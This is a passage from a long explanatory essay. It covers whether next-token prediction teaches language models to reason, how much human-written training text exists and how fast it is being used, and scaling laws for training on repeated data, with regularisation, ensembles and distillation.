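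Sutskever thinks models can go further. In an interview with Patel, he suggested asking a good enough predictor what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of ordinary people, because predicting them well means understanding the thoughts and ideas that produce their behaviour. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". The chess and invented-facts results don't test his claim.

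### What frequency does to a skill

The opposite argument starts with the training text, which mostly contains conclusions because that is what people publish. A mathematician may try a dozen approaches and publish only the one that worked, and a programmer may upload the corrected file without recording how they found the bug. A model trained on this text gets plenty of practice at producing text that looks like an answer, but much less at the work of reaching one.

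If predicting the next token taught general procedures, a model's accuracy shouldn't depend on how common a problem is on the web. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven simple tasks. One task used a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is traditionally used to hide spoilers online and appears over 100 times as often as a shift of 12, but the two are equally hard to decode. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

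The probability of the answer also affected performance, even on tasks where probability doesn't determine which answer is correct. These are some of GPT-4's scores.

| Task | What varies | Common or likely | Rare or unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | How likely the answer is as English | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | How likely the answer is as English | 97% | 53% |
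| Translate into Pig Latin | How common the variant of Pig Latin is | 42% | 23% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | How likely the original sentence is | 21% | 11% |

One would expect this from a system that does part of the procedure and fills in the rest with whatever usually comes next. The reverse also happened. GPT-4 was right when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply it by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

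Both models had some post-training, and McCoy and colleagues attribute the pattern to pretraining mainly because that stage is so much longer. They later ran the tests on o1, OpenAI's first model with heavy training for reasoning, and report in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) that it did much better, especially on rare variants of common tasks. But o1 still did better on likely text than on unlikely text, and needed fewer tokens of written thinking when the text was likely. These results date from 2023 and 2024, and they concern reliability on short procedures more than depth. Reliability still matters for long chains of reasoning, because one wrong step can spoil everything after it, so a method that works only some of the time on unfamiliar material is poorly suited to them.

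### A task that ordinary training fails to teach

Next-token training fails to teach some tasks however many examples it gets, so a scarcity of examples can't be the only problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built one such task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. Several paths lead outwards from a central point. The model gets the centre, a goal at the end of one path and a jumbled list of the links, and has to write the path from the centre to the goal.

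Suppose the centre is 12, the goal is 29, and the links are 5→63, 12→8, 71→29, 12→40, 8→71 and 40→5. The answer is 12, 8, 71, 29. The only difficulty is choosing whether to move first to 8 or to 40. An easy way to choose is to work backwards from the goal, since only 71 leads to 29, only 8 leads to 71, and 12 leads to 8.

In training, though, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it rather than from its own output, a practice called *teacher forcing*. To predict 71 after 12, 8, it only needs to find the link that starts at 8. The same look-up gives 29 after 71. The network quickly learns this shortcut and then learns nothing more from those tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan name the shortcut after Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer for cues.

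The network can therefore learn the real method only from the first move, a token that gives very little guidance. With a path of five links, the network has to chain five backward look-ups correctly before its guess improves at all. If it had ten possible operations to choose from at each step, there would be 100,000 combinations, and all but one would do no better than chance. This leaves no small adjustment that would lower the loss, and training depends on such adjustments to make progress.

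Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small transformers from scratch, a larger pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, a network of a different design. They trained each model on up to 200,000 examples until it fitted them all. On new examples of the same shape and size, the models were right about half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five, which is what random guessing would achieve. When given a wrong first move, the models almost always followed that path to its end, which shows that they had learned the shortcut.

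Two changes to training confirm the diagnosis. In the first, the researchers replaced the answer that the model sees during training with meaningless symbols, so it had to predict the whole path from the list of links. This made the task too hard to learn on most graphs, but on some of the easier ones the models fitted the training examples and also solved new ones. They learned the last tokens first and worked back from the goal. In the second, the model wrote the path in reverse, from the goal to the centre. Each token then needs only one look-up, and even networks trained from scratch learned the task.

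This criticism differs from the popular one, associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that a model's errors accumulate as it writes. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer contains an error 87% of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a model that fails this way has learned the right plan, which the path-finding models never did, but makes mistakes while carrying it out. It might therefore recover by checking its work and backtracking.

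Nobody has shown how much ordinary text is like this. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that novels are, since an author has to settle the backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it, but they haven't tested that. Sutskever's detective story would fit as well. The detective names the culprit and then explains how the clues fit together, and the explanation is much easier to predict once the name is given. If the explanation came first, each step would prepare for the next and the name would follow easily. The results with reversed paths suggest that a model learns a method far better from prediction when the text gives the steps before the result.

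### Does training make models compute ahead?

In principle, predicting the next token rewards a network for starting on a problem many tokens before it needs the answer. When the network predicts a later token, it can use the numbers it computed at earlier ones, so during training the backward pass also adjusts those earlier calculations to improve later predictions.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested whether models take advantage of this in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* They trained some transformers normally and others with that part of the backward pass cut, so that the computation at each position was trained only to predict its own next token. On an artificial task designed to require preparation, the normally trained models clearly prepared for later tokens. On ordinary text with a small model, the cut made little difference, because the computation useful for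 the next token was mostly useful for later tokens too. The cut made more difference in larger models, so the rhymes that Anthropic's researchers saw Claude choose in advance may reflect a kind of planning that small models hardly do.

### Which documents teach reasoning

Another way to find out what pretraining rewards is to trace a model's answers back to the training text that influenced them. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) does this for two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It uses *influence functions*, which estimate how much the probability of a given answer would change if a document had more or less weight in training. Applying the method to all the pretraining data would have taken too much computation, so the study used a sample of 2.5 billion tokens.

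For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they differed from question to question. For simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results. They often showed how to do that type of calculation, with a formula or code, and the same documents tended to be influential for many problems of that type.

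So the models had learned methods they could apply to new numbers, and hadn't just memorised results. This supports the view that scattered practice adds up, at least within one type of problem. It also agrees with a remark by Patel's believer, who finds it stunning that training on code makes models better at reasoning in ordinary language. But the problems took only a few steps, and the models wrote those steps out. Code and worked solutions are also the kinds of text that include the steps.

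### Changing what pretraining rewards

If the incentive is weak, developers can try to strengthen it. The simplest way is *multi-token prediction*, where the network predicts several upcoming tokens at once. It can't see the tokens in between, so it can't use shortcuts that depend on the previous word. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next four tokens with four separate output layers on top of a shared network. Their 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems on the programming test HumanEval than an ordinary model of the same size, and 17% more on MBPP. Small models gained nothing or got worse. The Chinese company DeepSeek has since used the method at full scale, pretraining its 671-billion-parameter model V3 to predict one extra token. But predicting two or four tokens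 ahead adds little incentive to reason through an argument that runs over pages.

Other methods let the model write out some thinking before it predicts. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) generates a short hidden thought after every token in ordinary text. The training program compares predictions of the next few words with and without the thought, then makes the model more likely to generate thoughts that improved its prediction of the true words. After this training, the open model Mistral 7B went from 5.9% to 10.9% on the GSM8K word problems without being trained on them. The thoughts helped most with tokens that were hard to predict, which have little weight in an average over all tokens.

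In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong and colleagues (2025) concentrated on such tokens from the start. A smaller model first picked out the positions in a set of mathematical texts where the next token was hard to guess. At those positions, the main model reasoned in writing before predicting the token, and it earned a reward if the prediction matched the text. After this training, the 14-billion-parameter model predicted difficult tokens more accurately by a few percentage points. Despite its name, the method began with a model that had already learned to reason by imitating the outputs of a stronger one.

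*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, replaces the right-or-wrong reward with a graded one. The reward is the increase in the log-probability of the true next token over a prediction made without thinking. If a written thought raises that token's probability from 4% to 80%, the reward is 3 nats, however rare such tokens are in the text as a whole. The average score of a 12-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics and science tests rose from 43% to 61%, a large gain, though the model had again already been pretrained.

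All three methods take a lot of computing time because they give up the parallelism of ordinary pretraining. The model has to generate a 100-token thought one token at a time, so a thought before each of a trillion training tokens would mean generating 100 trillion more. Generating thoughts only at the hard positions reduces that number, but the program then needs a way to find the positions where thinking would help, since many tokens are hard to predict only because they are arbitrary, like the digits of a telephone number.

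*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this by doing the thinking beforehand. It treats a published text as the compressed result of a longer train of thought, has a model guess that train of thought, and adds the guess to the training data. The network then learns from the thoughts and the text together by ordinary next-token prediction, with all positions processed in parallel. A model with about 1 billion parameters scored 25.4% on the MATH test after training this way on mathematical text, compared with 5.7% after training on the same amount of raw text. A stronger model had written the thoughts, so the small model may partly have been learning from the stronger one. In a further experiment, the small model wrote its own thoughts and kept improving over three rounds of writing and training.

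## How much text is there, and how fast is it being used?

Pretraining needs text whatever the training task, and the supply of human-written text is limited. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, and by 2025 Meta was using 40 trillion for a single model. The best-known estimate of how long this growth can continue comes from the research institute Epoch AI. Its paper *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. In 2024 the researchers changed their method and predicted a later date. The figures below come from that revision.

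### Counting the web

Nobody has a complete list of web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index. They checked how many results Google reported for each of 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of web text. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

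The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes, so 250 billion pages hold roughly 440 trillion tokens. The published figure is 510 trillion because the researchers simulated the uncertainty in each number instead of multiplying the middle values. Their range is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages and the basis of most open training datasets, holds about 130 trillion tokens.

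Much of this text is useless for training. Villalobos and colleagues think that, after removing duplicates, developers can use 10% to 40% of it without making the model noticeably worse. In one experiment they cite, the best results came from keeping a tenth of the original text, and adding the rest was no better than repeating that tenth. A model can learn from the same text more than once, so they also count repetition as extra supply, which multiplies the stock by 2 to 5.

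Using a middle value for each adjustment gives 510 trillion × 20% × 3.2, or about 326 trillion tokens. Epoch AI gives the result as 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Only about 100 trillion tokens of the central figure are unique text, and the rest come from training on that text more than once.

### When a training run would need all of it

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter turns a computing budget into a demand for text. Since C = 6ND and D = 20N, the number of tokens is

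$D = \sqrt{20C/6}$

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP therefore requires about 41 trillion tokens and a network with 2 trillion parameters. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP requires about 410 trillion tokens, which is more than the central estimate of the stock of text but well within the estimate's range.

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways and weighted them equally. The first continued the historical trend, in which the largest datasets grew by a factor of about 2.4 each year. The second applied the formula above to a forecast of computing budgets. Their median date for a model that uses the whole stock is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

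The range of dates is narrow for such an uncertain stock because the use of text is growing so fast. If use multiplies by 2.4 each year, a stock ten times as large would last only 2.6 years longer. New writing hardly changes this, because the web is expected to grow by no more than 10% a year.

The date also depends on *overtraining*, which means using more tokens per parameter than is best for the training budget. Developers overtrain because smaller models are cheaper to run, which matters when a model has millions of users. Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, about 11 times the usual ratio. For the same compute, overtraining by a factor of 5 takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, which moves Epoch AI's forecast to 2027. A factor of 100 moves it to 2025, because a training run of only 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need all 300 trillion tokens.

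Progress wouldn't stop as soon as new text ran out. Under the revised scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues, a balanced model trained on 300 trillion tokens would have 0.023 nats of removable error left, compared with Chinchilla's 0.16. Developers could keep enlarging the network without adding text, which would eventually remove just over half of the remaining error. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could sustain slowing progress for another three to six years before it levelled off.

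Those last hundredths of a nat may matter a lot for reasoning. A deduction that affects one token in 10,000, like the one in the previous section, would make up about 1.3% of the remaining error, compared with 0.2% for Chinchilla. So the text would run out just as such deductions became a bigger share of what was left to learn. These percentages extrapolate the formula far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit it, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

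### What developers have disclosed

The forecast can now be compared with two years of new models. The sizes below come mostly from the developers: *Kimi K2* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026), the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and the description DeepSeek published with its V4 models. The figures for Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, which here include later stages of pretraining, come from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Those for Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout come from *Slowdown After 2028*, a spring 2025 post by Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong.

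| Model | Developer | Year | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Ai2 | 2025 | 6.1 trillion |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 2025 | 11.2 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 2025 | 40 trillion |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 2026 | 8.2 trillion |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 2026 | 12.5 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | 2026 | 20 trillion |
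| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | More than 32 trillion |

Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Growth of 2.4 times a year would give 36 trillion in 2025, which is almost exactly what happened, and 86 trillion in 2026. None of these 2026 models comes close to that. The largest dataset in the table is 13% of Epoch AI's effective stock and about 40% of the 100 trillion different tokens. The true shares are probably lower, since some of the datasets include text that other models wrote.

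DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, so its pretraining took about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of what Nesov estimates for GPT-4 in 2022. With that much compute, the rule of 20 gives only 5.6 trillion training tokens. Developers with similar compute would reach a 300-trillion-token limit only if they overtrained enormously. The companies with the most compute could reach it, but they don't disclose how much text they use, so we can't conclude that the forecast was too gloomy.

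Even developers who release their models openly reveal little about their training data beyond its total size. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 openly released models, or groups of models, from 17 families. Developers adequately disclosed the amount of data for 37 of them, but gave the mix of subjects for only three and the mix of languages for only two. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens were written by people.

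The totals also overlap. About 70% of Motif 3's training text comes from collections that NVIDIA has published for anyone to use. Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion if another model's tokenizer had split the same text.

### Why sparse models need more text

The rule of 20 comes from dense networks, which use every parameter to process every token. Most of the large models in the table are *mixture-of-experts* networks, whose layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts. Each token passes through only a few of them. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 512 experts in each such layer and uses 22 of them for each token, so only 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters are active at a time.

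This design gives a better model for the same compute, because the amount of arithmetic depends on the active parameters. But Nesov points out that it also needs more text per active parameter. He cites a January 2025 paper on sparse models, which found that the best use of a given amount of compute takes about three times as many tokens per active parameter as in a dense model when one parameter in eight is active, and about six times as many when one in 32 is. An intuitive reason is that each expert is trained on only a small part of the text, which would be about 4% in Nemotron 3 Ultra if the tokens were spread evenly.

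He also replaces the starting value of 20 with 40, which Meta measured as the best ratio for its own data when it trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3. That gives 120 tokens per active parameter for the less sparse design and 240 for the sparser one. The table shows what each ratio would require at the budgets he projects.

| Compute for the largest run | Nesov's date | At 20 tokens per parameter | At 120 | At 240 |
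|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2024 | 32 trillion | 77 trillion | 110 trillion |
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2026 | 115 trillion | 283 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2028 or 2029 | 408 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,414 trillion |

By his estimate, a very sparse model could already need more text than Epoch AI's whole stock in 2026. Using 40 trillion tokens five times would count as at most 200 trillion, half of what that model needs. The less sparse model needs about 280 trillion, which a developer could reach by using 46 trillion tokens six times. The 2028 run would require using 100 trillion tokens 14 times, which he doubts would work well. He expects some of the compute to go to other uses, such as training on video.

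These figures are the amounts of text that would give the lowest loss, but a model trained on less can still be useful. A developer short of text could choose a denser network and give up some efficiency. The multipliers of three and six come from one study, and combining them with Meta's 40 assumes that the two effects multiply.

Nesov expects growth in compute to slow at about the same time as the text runs out. He estimates that the computing power of the largest training system grows about 3.55 times a year between 2022 and 2026, with much of that growth coming from higher spending. A leading system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and if spending kept growing at the same pace, one would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thinks nobody will pay $770 billion unless AI has become an enormous commercial success. Once budgets stop rising, growth would come only from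 cheaper chips, at about 1.4 times a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years.

One commenter expects compute to grow by a factor of 1.56 a year, partly because chip makers' profit margins should fall when buyers stop increasing their spending. Nesov replies that lower margins would shorten the 22 years by about three. In either case, demand for text would also grow more slowly. If compute grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, the optimal dataset size grows by only 18% a year.

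### Better text instead of more

The amount of text matters less if developers can find text that models learn more from. In 2022, Epoch AI estimated that there were only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, because it assumed that half of a good dataset had to come from sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments found that training on carefully filtered web pages could work better than training on such collections, and Epoch AI raised its estimate fivefold, before allowing for repeated training on the same text.

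An experiment from September 2026 compared the value of better text with that of better models. The experimenters chose one public model recipe and one public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small networks using different combinations of recipe and dataset. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web and uses a trained filter to pick the pages that should help a model most.

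At the largest budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, improvements in data reduced the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, and improvements in models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, based on the experimenters' annual figures, rather than the 44 that multiplying the two would suggest. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress across the field may be better data.

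The experimenters doubt that the 12-to-3.7 comparison holds for large models. By the rule of 20, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP trains a network of about 300 million parameters. A network that small can't store much, so it benefits from carefully selected text. A large network can also store what it learns from mediocre text, and it needs so much text that strict filtering would force the developer to repeat the same pages dozens of times. Many of the model improvements were also meant to keep very large training runs stable, which doesn't help a small run.

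The choice of test also makes these results less useful for judging reasoning. The scores came from ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple choice in ordinary English. The Pile, which contains many scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than OpenWebText, perhaps because little of that material helps with such questions. The datasets might have ranked differently on a test of long proofs or programs.

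Filtering doesn't create any text either. Most of the datasets in the experiment were different selections from Common Crawl, so the gain came from choosing better text from the same finite supply. NVIDIA now saves its best text for later in training. It trained Nemotron 3 Ultra first on 15 trillion tokens chosen for variety, then on 5 trillion chosen for quality.

Some readers of Nesov's post wondered whether more web text adds anything new. One argued that descriptions of 10,000 churches repeat the same lesson 10,000 times if the aim is to teach a model to work out what a building is for. Another replied that the world has many rare things, some of which come up only once in a hundred billion tokens, and that a larger dataset gives the model more examples of them. Both could be right, in which case extra text would keep improving a model's knowledge but do much less for its methods of reasoning.

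### Text that is hard to get

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens covers text on the public web, whether or not developers may use it. Site owners can put their pages behind a login or block the crawlers that collect text for AI companies. Publishers can charge for a licence or sue over unlicensed use.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, one of the first big copyright cases over AI training, a US federal judge ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought and scanned, but had no right to keep a library of pirated ones. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or around $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books.

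Those half a million books would hold about 70 billion tokens, or 0.2% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text. This assumes an average of 140,000 tokens per book, which comes from a sample that Villalobos and colleagues used to test tokenizers. Google estimated in 2010 that about 130 million different books existed, which would hold 18 trillion tokens at the same average length. Books can supply long, careful arguments that are rare on web pages, but scanning all of them would add less than half as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 4 Scout.

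Private text is far more plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about a quadrillion tokens, and messaging apps another quadrillion. The second figure may be somewhat low, because they seem to have multiplied instead of dividing when converting words to tokens. Adding both figures to a generous estimate of the text on the web would delay the shortage by about a year and a half.

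They doubt that developers will get much of this private text. Training on private messages would violate the privacy of people who never expected that use, and the messages are split among rival companies. Their quality is probably poor as well. Everyday chats seldom contain long chains of dependent steps, so they would increase the token count more than they would improve reasoning. Records of people's work could be more useful, but the estimate doesn't count them separately. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes claims by Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever that the supply is exhausted, and notes that almost all of these models learned from the public web.

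Paying people to write more wouldn't fill the gap either. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words in a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers can afford to commission only small amounts of specialised text.

### Video, audio and images

Pictures and video could supplement text, but it is hard to say how many text tokens a picture is worth. Villalobos and colleagues assume 30, which is between an estimate of three, based on the information in an image, and the hundreds of tokens that image models use. At 30 tokens each, ten years of the world's photographs come to about 300 trillion tokens.

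For video, they count one such image per second and estimate 1,350 trillion tokens. Their stated assumptions seem to give about three times as much. They assume that people upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube each year, which makes 300 trillion tokens over ten years, not the 100 trillion they report, and that YouTube is only 7% of internet traffic. The larger figure would make video several times the size of the raw web. But they also point out that most of the useful information in a video may be in the speech. If someone talked at 160 words a minute through every second of ten years of YouTube, the transcripts would hold only about 30 trillion tokens before filtering.

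Scientific instruments produce much more. Astronomy and genomics generate several million terabytes a year, perhaps 10¹⁸ tokens, but these data are noisy and repetitive, and nobody knows how much they would help a language model.

There is less evidence on whether any of this teaches reasoning. Earlier experiments that Villalobos and colleagues cite found some benefit from training on equal parts text and another medium, which is encouraging but weak evidence about long deductions. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model pretrained on text and images together. Fine-tuning on text alone was then enough to bring out its ability to reason about images, while adding visual examples designed by people made it generalise less well. In that case a skill practised in text carried over to images, but making up for a shortage of text would require transfer in the other direction, such as training on video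 making a model better at following a proof.

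## What is gained by training on the same text again?

A developer who runs short of new text can train on the old text again. A second pass helps, because a network doesn't learn everything it can from a page in one small adjustment. But after enough passes the network starts to *overfit*, which means it memorises details of the page, such as one blogger's misspellings, that don't help it predict other text. The loss on the training text keeps falling, while the loss on *held-out* text, which the network never trains on, levels off and then rises.

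Memorising may be especially bad for reasoning. The first time a network trains on a detective novel, working through the clues is one way to predict the culprit's name. By the tenth time, it may have memorised the name, in which case training no longer rewards the deduction.

The Chinchilla law treats every training token as fresh, even when the text is repeated. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) used the law to choose the model size and number of passes for training on 500 million unique tokens. For a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, this gave 390 million parameters and 8 passes, and the model reached a held-out loss of 2.94. For twice the budget, it gave 700 million parameters and 10 passes, but the loss was 3.02, so the extra compute made the model worse.

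### A discount on repeated tokens

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, proposed a correction that later work has built on or argued with. They assumed that each pass over the text is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before it. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximated as

$D' = U + U R^{*}\,(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}})$

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats (passes minus one), and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as all the passes together. D′ replaces D in the Chinchilla law, and a similar discount applies to parameters beyond what the text can support. A fit to 182 training runs gives an estimate of 15.39 for R*. For four passes, R is 3, so D′ is 1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39)) = 3.73 times U.

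| Passes | Worth this many times the unique text | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.73 | 91% of a fresh one |
| 16 | 10.58 | 64% |
| 60 | 16.06 | 26% |

However many passes a network makes over the same text, their total value never exceeds 16.39 times that of a single pass. Going from 16 passes to 60 takes nearly four times the compute for a given network but raises the total value by only about half.

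The common advice that four passes over the same text are nearly as good as training on fresh text comes from Muennighoff and colleagues. They trained a model of 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion fresh tokens, and another on 44 billion tokens four times over. The second model's held-out loss was only 0.5% higher. They also found that Python code could replace up to half of the training text without lowering scores on ordinary language tasks. Scores on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, jumped as soon as they added any code.

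With this formula, the loss can level off but never rise. Some of their models did get worse with more passes over the same text, but they removed these models as outliers before fitting because they expected that better training settings could prevent this.

### A penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues put the damage into the law as a separate term:

$L = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/(U(1+R))^{\beta} + P \cdot R \cdot N/U$

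The third term counts every repeated token in full. The last term is a penalty, with a fitted constant P, that grows with the number of repeats and the number of parameters per unique token. In a fuller version, the penalty is $P \cdot R^{\delta} \cdot (N/U^{\gamma})^{\kappa}$, so each extra pass can do more harm than the one before, as it did in the experiments. These used hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 passes.

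For the larger of the two budgets above, the fuller law predicted that a model with 2.2 billion parameters and only three passes would do best. That model reached a loss of 2.88, compared with 3.02 for the model selected using the Chinchilla law and 2.96 for the one selected using Muennighoff's formula.

Muennighoff and colleagues had made the opposite recommendation, for smaller networks and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants in the underlying Chinchilla law, which Muennighoff's team had fitted to data from Hoffmann and colleagues rather than to their own training runs. Those constants explain 71% of the variation in losses from Muennighoff's single-pass runs, which involve no repetition. Refitted constants explain 99% and bring the two analyses into agreement.

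Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition by finding how much fresh text would have given the same loss as each repeated run. On average, a token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh ones. But in about a quarter of the runs where they could make the comparison, the final loss was higher than after a single pass over the same text. A discount formula can't represent such runs, because the lowest value it can assign to repeated tokens is zero.

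They also worked out how many passes it takes for repeated tokens to fall to half the value of fresh ones:

$R_c \approx 2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}$

Here D counts all training tokens, including repeats. In the reported runs, the limit on repetition was four or five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. An overtrained model should therefore tolerate more repetition.

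Their results explain why earlier studies disagreed about large networks. With the text fixed at a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a network of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. When the text grew with the network, the best number hardly changed. The order of the repeats also matters, since repeating one portion several times before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, which is more than a nat per token if a token is four bytes.

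### The compute-data law

Qin and colleagues kept the idea of a discount but let it vary. In their compute-data law, a model trains on D fresh tokens and D′ derived ones, which may be repeats or paraphrases. The total counts as D + ηD′ fresh tokens, where

$\eta = \dfrac{R^{*}}{r}\,(1 - e^{-r/R^{*}}), \qquad R^{*} = K\,(D/N)^{\rho}\,N^{\sigma}$

and r is D′/D, the number of extra passes. R* is again a ceiling: no amount of repetition can add more than R* times the original text. They fitted the constants to models of 14 to 600 million parameters. For repetition, the logarithm of K is 10.93, ρ is −0.42 and σ is −0.41. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, this puts the ceiling at about 14 for a network of 30 million parameters and about 4 for one of 600 million. Since ρ and σ are so close, N nearly cancels out of the formula, and the ceiling depends mostly on how much text there is to begin with.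 The more text a developer has, the less repeating it adds.

The law divides training into three regimes. A run is *compute-bound* while further passes still lower the loss, *data-bound* when only new text would lower it, and *model-bound* when only a larger network would. The compute-bound regime shrinks as networks and datasets grow. Extrapolating from the law, Qin and colleagues endorse the four-pass rule only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, with fewer passes beyond that.

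Qin and colleagues found that derived tokens lose value as tokens per parameter increase, but Chai and Xiong measured a rise in value. Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement to the method of estimating a token's value by working backwards from a fitted curve. Where the curve is nearly flat, an error of a few thousandths in the loss becomes a large error in the estimated value.

Qin and colleagues had a 1.7-billion-parameter model paraphrase each document up to 16 times, for example as a list of questions or a table. At 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrases worked better than plain repetition for networks below about 50 million parameters and worse for those above about 190 million. By their constants, a network of 600 million parameters could gain the equivalent of at most 0.7 times its original text from paraphrases, compared with 4 times from repeats. They expect paraphrasing to become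 ineffective at 7 billion parameters, but this forecast covers only one small rewriting model and a handful of styles.

### Regularisation, ensembles and distillation

*Regularisation* is any change to training that discourages memorising. The most common kind is *weight decay*, which shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero at every step, so that a pattern persists only if the text keeps reinforcing it. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cuts the overfitting constant P by about 70%. Strong weight decay raises the loss of models that see their text only once, but with 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOP it lowered the loss from 3.14 to 3.01.

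In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how good a model could get from a fixed 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. With standard settings, a network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. After they tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes over the text for each network size, the loss fell steadily as networks grew. The best weight decay for the larger networks was over 30 times the usual value.

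They then tried *ensembles*, training several networks separately on the same text from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. This helps, probably because each network happens to pick up different patterns.

| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard settings, best result | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, ever larger networks | 3.43 |
| Ever more networks of 300 million parameters | 3.27 |
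| Ever more networks, each ever larger | 3.17 |

Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last row. The last three rows are limits estimated from fitted curves. The best ensemble they trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters, did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text.

Running many networks for every word would take a lot of computation. *Distillation* avoids this by training a new model on the output of others. Eight networks of 300 million parameters generated text, and a single new network of that size trained on it together with the original text. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best network of that size trained in the ordinary way. This preserved 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Distilling a single network into a new one of the same design also produced a better network.

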